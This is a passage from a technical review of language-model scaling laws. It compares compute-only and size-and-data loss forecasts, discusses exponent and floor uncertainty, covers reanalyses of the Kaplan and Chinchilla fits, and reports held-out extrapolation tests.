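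Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, offer a more sensitive test of whether runs lie on the right path. They subtract the irreducible loss from each model's learning curve and rescale it so that compute and reducible loss both equal 1 at the end of training. For the additive law, if D has the compute-optimal relation to N, the rescaled curve at a fraction x of the run is

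[(α/β)x^−β + 1] / [(α/β) + 1].

Model size has dropped out, so the curves of small and large models should coincide. In simulations, scaling the data slightly wrong barely changed the final losses but visibly separated the curves. The same happened with transformers trained on chess games when the number of tokens grew with model size to the power 1.2 instead of the fitted 1.02. A forecaster can therefore detect a drift in the allocation between model size and data before it shows up in the loss, but this requires complete learning curves and an estimate of the loss floor.

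The most practical limitation of L(C) is that it cannot reliably forecast the loss of a run that departs from the compute-optimal path. Suppose a developer with ten times GPT-3's compute wants a model that is cheap to use, and trains 10 billion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens. The compute law predicts a loss of 1.88 for this budget. The size-and-data law predicts 1.91, which makes the reducible loss 19% higher. Such over-training is common for models meant for heavy use. A compute law would work if the developer fitted it to small models that were all over-trained by the same factor relative to the optimum, but it would have a larger k and be useless for any other division of compute between parameters and tokens.

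### How errors grow with distance

Under either law, errors in the fitted exponents produce larger forecast errors the further the law is extrapolated. If the fitted γ is off by Δ, the forecast of reducible loss at R times the compute is off by a factor of R^Δ. An error of 0.005 over four orders of magnitude gives 10^0.02, or about 5%. At a reducible loss of 0.2 nats this is only 0.01 nats, but because loss falls slowly with compute, it corresponds to a 35% error in the compute needed to reach a given loss. An error of 0.02 over the same distance shifts the reducible loss by 20%.

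Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, make the same point more generally, that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. That distance is best measured from near the middle of the fitted data, where the line is most certain. For runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP and a target of 10²⁵, it is closer to five and a half orders of magnitude than to the four that separate the target from the largest run.

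The size-and-data law spreads this error over two exponents. When compute grows 10,000-fold along the compute-optimal path, parameters grow about 64-fold and tokens about 156-fold. An error of 0.005 in the same direction in both α and β shifts the reducible loss by only about 2.4%, half as much as the same error in γ. Errors in opposite directions largely offset each other. For example, if α is 0.01 too high and β is 0.007 too low, γ is almost exactly right. L(N,D) can therefore give a good forecast along the path even when the fit attributes the wrong shares of the improvement to size and data, but the same mistake would make the forecast for a heavily over-trained model inaccurate.

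The floor, E, causes more trouble because errors in it are tied to errors in the exponent. Suppose the compute law with the Chinchilla constants is exactly true, and a forecaster has runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP but does not know E. A curve can match the losses at both ends of that range with a floor of 1.59, which is 0.1 too low, and an exponent of 0.140, or with a floor of 1.79, which is 0.1 too high, and an exponent of 0.170. Both curves stay within 0.02 nats of the true loss across the range, so ordinary noise could hide the difference. At 10²⁵ FLOP the curves give losses of 1.79 and 1.90, while the true loss is 1.85. The change in exponent offsets about half of the error in the floor, but the forecasts still differ by 0.11 nats, when the true reducible loss is 0.16.

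Switching between the laws does not remove this uncertainty, because E is the same constant in both and both fits already include the runs that constrain it best. Those are the largest runs with compute well divided between model size and data, where the size and data terms are both small.

### Whether the exponent should stay constant

So far γ has been a fixed number that the forecaster estimates with some error. Extrapolation also assumes that γ stays fixed beyond the tested range, and theories of scaling differ on whether it does.

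Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that three general properties of transformers fix the exponents, and that the details of the data change only the coefficients. The softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities, makes gradients shrink as predictions sharpen, so loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions adds an error proportional to 1/width, and averaging over similar layers leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. The parameter count N grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, both errors fall as N^(−1/3). With data D standing in for training time, the exponents for model size and data, α and β, are both 1/3, and the compute exponent γ is 1/6.

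A forecaster would then have to fit only E and k, and there would be no error in the exponent. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, an exponent of 1/6 predicts a reducible loss 11% lower than an exponent of 0.1535 does. The evidence is compatible with the theory but does not test it very precisely. When Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent freely for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their fits to the 2022 Chinchilla data fix the exponents at their theoretical values and exclude runs with too little training. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

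*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives the data exponent from the text instead. In its account, a model can use a word n tokens back only if its training set is large enough to distinguish the correlation at that distance from sampling noise. Correlations weaken as a power of n, and noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, so the usable context grows as a power of the data. The uncertainty about the next token, in turn, falls as a power of the usable context length. Dividing the exponent for uncertainty by twice the exponent for correlations gives the data exponent without further fitting. For short stories written by a language model, the two exponents are 0.325 and 0.88, which give a data exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, they are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Small transformers trained on each collection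 improved at about those rates.

If this theory is right, changing the data mixture between the small runs and the large one changes β, and therefore γ. With a size exponent of 0.34, the two data exponents would give γ of about 0.12 and 0.10. The data exponent may also change within a single collection as the training set grows. In the Wikipedia text, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. The prediction uses only the short-range rate because the experiments did not reach further. With a larger training set, the longer-range correlations would also matter, and the theory's formula would then give a different exponent. The theory covers only models limited by data, not by size or compute, and the paper proposing it leaves open whether it holds at current scales.

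Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be true at different stages of training. While a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the statistics of the data would set the exponent, at roughly 0.14 to 0.19. Once the predictions sharpen, the exponent would rise to 1/3. In that case, a forecaster who includes many briefly trained models would underestimate the slope and forecast too high a loss.

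Models simpler than transformers give several exponents, depending on what limits learning. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan describe compute-optimal scaling as a trade-off between training time and model size, each with its own exponent, much as in the derivation of γ above. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), they let the model's internal features change during training, and the compute exponent takes one of three forms. For hard tasks, it is still the product of the time and size exponents divided by their sum. For easier tasks, a correction proportional to 1/N replaces the limit set by model size, and for the easiest, noise from SGD determines the rate.

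The data can also cause a change of regime. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models a dataset as clusters of examples that require the same behaviour. Below a critical density of connections, there are many separate clusters, and a larger model improves mostly by learning more of them. Above that density, one giant cluster dominates, and a larger model improves by fitting it more finely, so loss follows a power law with a different exponent. Near the critical density, loss as a function of data is a combination of two power laws, so the slope changes gradually until one of them dominates. Brill tested this only on small artificial regression problems.

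Experiments cannot yet settle whether γ is constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curvature in loss against compute, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* also found curvature. But a floor on the loss bends the curve on logarithmic axes even when γ is constant. The second study allowed for a floor and got an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 value. Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence that γ is constant. They prove that learning curves can collapse onto one another only if reducible loss along the compute-optimal path is a power law, and they observed a close collapse. However, they tested transformers of 10 to 80 million parameters trained on images and chess games, over less than two orders of magnitude in compute.

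Paquette and colleagues' linear model shows how long a wrong exponent can persist. Its optimal behaviour divides into four main phases, according to whether model size, badly aligned features or SGD noise limits progress. The exponent eventually settles within each phase, but the measured values were still changing with a day of computing on one A100 graphics processor, which the paper calls a "potential warning for empirically derived scaling laws". In the phase with the features described earlier, noise limits progress only after a certain number of steps, and small experiments can end before then. By the paper's formulas, these experiments would give an exponent of about 0.74, while larger ones would settle at 0.64. Extrapolating the small-run exponent over four more orders of magnitude of compute would put the loss too low by a factor of more than two. A size-and-data law fitted to the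 same small runs would also lack the noise term.

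## Reanalyses of published scaling-law fits

A scaling law is more trustworthy for forecasting if different analysts get much the same law from the same runs. Several groups have checked published laws by refitting the data or repeating the original experiments. Much of their work began with a disagreement about how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. The causes of that gap also affect the relation between loss and compute.

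### How the Chinchilla study measured the exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with compute. In one, they trained each model size with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and used the whole training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values. This gave an exponent of 0.50 for model size. Comparing final losses at nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the additive law L(N,D) to the final losses of all the runs gave 0.46.

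Exponents this close can still imply quite different compute budgets for the same model size. A model with 1 trillion parameters is the best choice for a budget of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the training-curve method, but for 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the additive fit.

For a large-scale test, they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. It predicted text better on every part they tested of the Pile, a public text collection. The comparison confirmed that models had been too large for their data, but it could not confirm the exponent, which can't be determined from two runs at one compute budget.

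The relationship between loss and compute was less settled than the best way to divide compute between model size and data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted straight lines, on logarithmic axes, to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the frontier of loss against compute, and the slopes differed. Projections from very small models therefore disagreed with projections from larger ones, a problem the paper left for future work.

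They attributed the gap with the 2020 exponent to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be in a run designed to stop there, so short runs looked worse than they should have. The schedule does affect the loss, but later experiments showed that it explains little of the gap in the exponent.

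### Parameters left out of the count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the way the 2020 study counted parameters. It left out the embedding tables, while the 2022 study included them. The tables grow in proportion to a model's width. The other parameters grow as the cube of the width, if depth and width increase together. For the model shapes in the Chinchilla study, this gives

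total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N leaves out the embeddings. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, whereas one with 1 billion has only 1.05 billion. Over the range where embeddings go from most of the model to a small part of it, the non-embedding count grows faster than the total, which makes the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute.

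Pearce and Song first checked this without training any models. They used the additive law to generate loss curves for 20 hypothetical models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion as in the 2020 study, and measured the frontier using that study's way of counting. With the original Chinchilla constants, they measured an exponent of 0.74, although the law's true exponent is 0.46. With a corrected set, they measured 0.78, although the true exponent is 0.51. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, changing the learning-rate schedule only moved the all-parameter exponent between 0.46 and 0.49.

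The same simulation explains most of the difference between the compute laws. In the unadjusted 2020 law, loss falls as C^−0.057. In the Chinchilla law, only the reducible loss, the part above a fixed floor, falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178 depending on the constants. Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated small models, again leaving out embeddings, and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069. Leaving out the floor and the embeddings gave an exponent less than half the true one.

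Part of the reason is that the counting error makes the curve straighter. Undercounting compute moves every run to the left, but it moves the smallest runs furthest, which stretches the steep early part of the curve. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and always including a floor on the loss.

Their account does not explain the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly. The figure of 0.73 includes Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. The simulation has no batch-size effects, so it is comparable with the corrected figure.

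### Warm-up and tuning in small models

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues addressed the remaining discrepancy in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in a close copy of the 2020 set-up, then changed one thing at a time. They analysed more than 900 runs on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
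|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

When counting compute, Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings and the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the replication and 90% for the smallest.

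Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used 3,000 warm-up steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens, more than many of the small models needed for their whole run. These models had to train for longer than was otherwise optimal to get past the warm-up. This made the estimated optimal number of tokens too high at low compute, so it seemed to grow slowly as compute increased, and most of the extra compute seemed to belong in model size. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

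The batch size of half a million tokens caused a related problem, because the best small runs had only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one further optimizer setting separately for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.5. On RefinedWeb, the best ratio of tokens to parameters had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the reproduction of the 2020 experiments, but with these changes it stayed between 14 and 16.

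These final runs kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for the exponent cannot be right. Porian and colleagues also recovered the adjusted 2020 figure, getting 0.72 with tuned settings but the old warm-up and compute count.

Porian and colleagues' results for loss show that the 2020 compute law did not describe the true frontier. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at the largest. The 2020 curve looked plausible because the undercounted compute offset the inflated losses. Of the set-ups they compared, only the tuned runs followed a power law (with a floor) that extrapolated well. A run of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three times the largest budget in the fit, landed on that trend. They suggest treating a smooth, predictable frontier as a sign that the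 runs on it are well tuned.

### The refitted Chinchilla constants

The 2022 study also had a fault in its additive fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found it in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the original losses. They recovered the data from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper that showed each run's model size and compute by position and its loss by colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they excluded five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and repeated the original fitting procedure on the other 240.

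| Constant | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Exponent for reducible loss against compute, γ | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |

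The unrounded values come from comments in the paper's source files. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, which accounts for most of the poor match between the published law and the recovered losses.

The rest came from the optimizer that fitted the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it, which made the values small enough to trigger the stopping rule too early. One of the study's lead authors later confirmed this. The same fault made the results implausibly precise. Each time the analysts resampled the data, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the published 80% interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider, and calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000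 training runs.

When the search is run to completion, the additive law agrees with the other two Chinchilla methods. At Chinchilla's compute budget, it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, instead of about 70. Most of the earlier disagreement among the methods came from a computing error, so it was weak evidence against the additive form. The uncertainty is still wide at larger scales. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

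### Both sets of constants at 10²⁶ FLOP

Each set of constants implies a compute law through the formula derived earlier. For the refit it is

L(C) ≈ 1.817 + 2,710/C^0.178.

The table compares the losses that the laws predict for compute-optimal runs.

| Compute (FLOP) | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
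| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

Between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, where much of the data lies, the refit and the unrounded published law agree to within about 0.01 nats. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit is 0.08 nats above the rounded law. Its higher floor adds 0.13 nats, but its steeper exponent offsets about 0.05 of that by lowering the reducible loss from 0.109 to 0.063 nats. As compute grows further, both reducible losses shrink towards zero and the gap approaches 0.13 nats.

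These possibilities were hard to tell apart using the data because a change in the floor can offset a change in the data term. At 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term add up to 2.00 nats with the unrounded published constants and 2.01 with the refitted ones, even though B is five times larger in the refit.

A gap of 0.08 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. The rounded law reaches a loss of 1.88 with 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute needed under the refit. Under the refit, no amount of compute reaches the rounded law's forecast of 1.80, which is below the refitted floor. The refit's forecast also depends on whether five outlier runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept them, the fitted floor rose to 1.89, and those constants give a loss of about 1.93 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

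The laws disagree far more about how large a model to train and on how much data. At this budget, the rounded constants give 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, while the refit gives 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. But loss changes so little near the best size that, if the refit is correct, following the rounded constants would raise it by only 0.005 nats.

### Fits that match the data equally well

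Even a correct optimizer returns only one of many curves that fit the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much these curves can differ. They fitted the additive law to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, with a procedure close to the one used in 2022. Then they searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

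Some of that spread came from poor optimization, since the original fitting errors were between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better optimization does not remove the problem. In an artificial data set with a single input, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum but differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed. L(C) has the same form, with one input and a floor, so forecasters who use it can face the same problem even though it has three constants instead of five.

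These factors need careful reading because, near the loss floor, a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute, as with the two Chinchilla fits. The search also looked for extreme curves and did not estimate how probable they are. Still, reporting one fitted curve without a range leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Analysts also differ in many other choices, which Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025). According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the survey found that equations, fitting errors, optimizers and starting points vary widely and that papers often fail to report them. Lourie and colleagues cite its findings that many laws are hard to reproduce and that those from models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Their own experiments gave more encouraging results for small models, provided that the tuning was thorough. Small models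 need thorough tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Of the settings the team sampled at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Mlodozeniec and Frei describe a 2026 critique of the method of comparing runs at fixed compute. In it, Czech and colleagues showed that fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget can bias the estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The true curve is not a parabola, so the estimate shifts when the tested model sizes cover a wide range or lie mostly on one side of the minimum.

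Other reanalyses question the additive equation itself. *Skaling* (2026) tests a form that links the size and data terms:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^δ.

Setting δ to 1 gives the Chinchilla law. On Farseer, a full grid of runs, the linked form cut the error by about two thirds when extrapolating to larger models and by more than half when extrapolating to more tokens, but by only 6% for the most distant runs. With an L-shaped subset of the grid, it cut the error for the most distant runs by 84%. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also found that forms with an interaction between size and data worked particularly well for models trained on unusually little or unusually much text.

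Even if the additive form is wrong in this way, the reducible loss along the compute-optimal path is still a power law in compute, now with the exponent δαβ/(α+β). Raising the bracket to a power does not change which N and D minimize it, so the best division of compute stays the same. A forecaster who fits L(C) directly does not need to know δ.

A size-and-data law is useful for predicting loss at other ratios of tokens to parameters only if the fitted runs cover different ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits to runs that all had the same ratio. For runs at other ratios, the Chinchilla form then explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and the 2020 form of L(N,D) explained 50%. The second figure may be partly due to the optimizer stopping early. In 183 of 900 fits of the 2020 form, it left two of the four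 constants almost exactly at their starting values.

### Stability of loss forecasts and allocation exponents

The choices that alter the allocation exponent are often not the ones that alter the loss forecast. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74 in Pearce and Song's small models, yet Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable loss law from every way of counting parameters. Learning-rate decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57 in experiments by Porian and colleagues, but when Lourie and colleagues added it, the squared error of their loss forecasts for the largest models fell by 98%. A forecaster cannot skip the decay and subtract a constant from the loss afterwards, because Ajroldi and colleagues found that the benefit of decay varies with model size, training tokens, learning rate and batch size.

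Loss forecasts vary less than recommended model sizes. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model size of about 35 trillion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size given by the rounded Chinchilla constants. Different fits to the Chinchilla data give loss forecasts from 1.79 to 1.93 nats, a spread of about 8%. The spread is small in percentage terms because most of each forecast is irreducible loss. The reducible loss, which determines how much a developer can still gain from more compute, ranges from 0.04 to 0.11 nats in the same fits.

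The 2020 compute law forecasts a loss about half a nat lower for this budget, mostly because it sets no floor on the loss. The law was unreliable even though it predicted from compute, because the analysts extended a straight line through small runs that were badly tuned and whose compute they had undercounted.

The compute law does require less searching. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting L(N,D) requires an accurate minimum loss at many combinations of model size and data, whereas fitting L(C) requires only the lowest losses along one curve. Finding each minimum can take hundreds of trial settings, so a developer with a fixed budget can tune the runs for a compute law more thoroughly.

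## Controlled tests of predictions on larger held-out models

Several curves can match the same runs about equally well, so a close fit is weak evidence that a law forecasts well. A stricter test is to fit the law to small runs, freeze its constants, and compare its predictions with the measured losses of larger, held-out runs. To compare two laws fairly, an analyst fits both to the same small runs and tests both on the same large ones.

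Most such tests are retrospective, meaning the analyst holds out large runs that already exist. This can unintentionally bias the result. For example, an analyst who tries five equations and publishes the one that best predicts the held-out runs has used those runs to choose the equation. Making the forecast before training the large models avoids this problem.

A held-out test measures a scaling law's accuracy for one training recipe, over the distance extrapolated. It can't establish that the law will hold thousands of times further out, partly because the loss floor may still be unknown. For example, *Skaling* estimates the floor from the 404 runs of the Farseer grid as 0.45 with the additive law and 0.03 with its linked form, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power. The paper does not conclude that loss can fall almost to zero, because no run was large enough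 for its loss to level off.

A small percentage error in loss also corresponds to a much larger percentage error in compute, as the two Chinchilla fits showed. With the refitted constants, a 1% error in loss corresponds to about 30% more compute at 10²¹ FLOP, and to a factor of four to seven in compute at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Compute against size and data on the same runs

Very few published studies report errors for L(C) and L(N,D) on the same held-out runs. The most direct comparison for loss is in *Skaling*, a paper by researchers at Meta. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, or 112 runs in total. The full set of runs covers models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and training compute from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the runs in a group are about evenly spaced,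 the group's largest held-out run used roughly ten times the compute of its largest fitted run.

The team fitted each size-and-data law once, to the remaining runs from all groups. They fitted the compute law, a power law with a floor, separately in each group, following a method DeepSeek had used. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss. The Farseer law is a nine-constant equation in which the data term depends on model size.

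| Law | 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter | 10 to 40 (near the optimum) | 56 to 158 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute law, one per ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Additive L(N,D) | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer L(N,D) | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Linked L(N,D) | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |

The compute law had a lower error than the additive law at every range of ratios, and its overall error was less than half as large. But both of the more flexible size-and-data laws had a lower overall error than the compute law, so the advantage of forecasting from compute depended on which equation it was compared with. Near the optimum, the compute law's error was 0.11 percentage points lower than the linked law's. This is close to a tie, because the variation among the groups was much larger (a standard deviation of 0.39 points for the compute law).

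The additive law did worst near the optimum, where most developers would want to use it. This fits the earlier argument that if an equation is wrong, runs at extreme ratios can distort all its constants. A compute law fitted at one ratio avoids this problem.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The compute law had three constants fitted separately for each ratio, or 42 in all, while the additive law had five for the whole grid. But each compute-law fit used only the runs at its own ratio. *Skaling* treats the compute law's results as an upper limit on how well a one-variable law can predict along a fixed ratio, and notes that such a law can't help a developer choose the ratio.

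The additive law also failed a longer extrapolation from the Meta team's own grid of 134 runs, which reached about 10²¹ FLOP. Although it explained 99.2% of the variation in loss within the fitted range, its average error on three further runs at about 10²² FLOP was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the linked law. When the team fitted both laws only to the runs that used the least compute, the errors on the three 10²² FLOP runs rose to 14.6% for the additive law and 1.2% for the linked law.

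The additive law was about as accurate as the linked law on Farseer's code data and on the original Chinchilla runs. In both cases, the fitted power in the linked law was between 0.77 and 0.90, close to 1, the value at which the two laws are identical.

### Predicting success on tasks

The other direct comparison of predictors measures success at solving problems, so its results do not automatically carry over to loss. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

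They fitted three laws to the negative logarithm of pass-at-k. The first used training compute, the second used parameters and training tokens, and the third used the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. To test each law, they fitted it to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the result of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model (2.16 × 10²² FLOP), and repeated this with higher limits.

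No predictor was clearly best. On GSM8K, the law with parameters and tokens fitted the existing checkpoints more closely than the compute law, but did not predict the largest model significantly better. Its slight advantage for small k disappeared for larger k. The compute law became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, or about 30 for k = 10,000. Even then, its error for k = 1 and k = 100 levelled off at about 10% of the negative log pass rate. The law with parameters and tokens became reliable at a factor between 100 and 300.

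The reference-solution law looked more stable. On GSM8K, its constants settled even when the fitted models used 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, however, its exponent was stable over about two orders of magnitude of compute, compared with three for the compute law. The input to the reference-solution law is the probability that the large model itself gives to the reference solutions, which a developer can't measure before training that model.

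The compute law did well for a predictor that ignores the ratio of tokens to parameters. That ratio varied widely among the checkpoints because the Pythia models trained on up to 300 billion tokens whatever their size. But each benchmark had only 128 problems, so noise in the pass rates may have hidden differences between the predictors that would be visible in loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues also derive a limitation of compute laws fitted at a fixed ratio of D to N. When N and D grow together, the size term falls as C^(−α/2) and the data term as C^(−β/2). A single power law can match their sum over a limited range, but the slower-falling term eventually dominates, so the extrapolated loss will be too low. The effect is small with the refitted Chinchilla constants, where α/2 is 0.174 and β/2 is 0.183, but it would be serious if α and β were far apart.

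In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute. They used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and assumed that the negative logarithm of accuracy at compute C is A/C^α. The law has no floor because they assumed that accuracy can reach 100%. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero.

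They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, or 4.7% of the measured accuracy. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. A more complicated curve with a bend in it was off by 2.5 points on average.

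Krajewski and colleagues also tried a law with separate terms for model size and data. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points, or 6.4% of the measured accuracy. These results don't show which of the two laws predicts better, because the test of the second law also held out every run with 160 tokens per parameter, including small ones.

Many developers predict a model's accuracy in two stages, first forecasting its loss on the correct answers and then converting that loss into accuracy. In the Apple experiments, two versions of this method had average errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, while the direct law's error in the same comparison was 2.0%. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

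### Size-and-data laws on larger models

Other studies test size-and-data laws on held-out models without comparing them with a compute law. Ajroldi and colleagues did so for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models. They trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of model size and token count, and kept the lowest loss. They then fitted the law without the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used it to predict that model's losses.

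On the held-out model, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 nats for the additive law and 0.0056 nats for the linked law. For comparison, when the team trained a 50-million-parameter model with five random seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. The linked law's error was about twice that standard deviation, and the additive law's was more than six times it.

The additive law's errors increased with the amount of training text for small models and decreased with it for large ones, which means extra text helped large models more. An additive law cannot represent this, because its data term is the same for every model size. The team considered adding an interaction term, G/(N^δ D^γ), but matching the errors would require a negative G, and the law could then predict that a larger model or more text increases the loss. The linked law avoids this problem. Its fitted power was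 0.41, similar to the value for Farseer.

From the linked law, Ajroldi and colleagues derived the loss of compute-optimal runs:

L(C) = 1.030 + 60.9/C^0.084.

This curve was not tested against a compute law fitted directly to the best runs. The held-out result also settles little about much larger models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the typical errors of the curve and of the additive law fitted to the same runs differ by only about 0.01 nats. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the curve gives a loss of 1.43 nats and is still falling, whereas the additive law has a floor of 1.42 nats (standard error 0.25), below which loss cannot fall.

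The extrapolation was short because the next-largest model in the series has 983 million parameters. Ajroldi and colleagues conclude that laws from small models can extrapolate over roughly one order of magnitude and leave open whether they hold much further.

A much longer extrapolation succeeded in particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions, into 210 categories. They fitted the additive law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. After fitting the law, they trained five larger models, with 16 to 397 million parameters, using 5 to 113 times the largest fitted budget. The predicted losses differed from the measured ones by 0.26% on average and by at most 0.66%.

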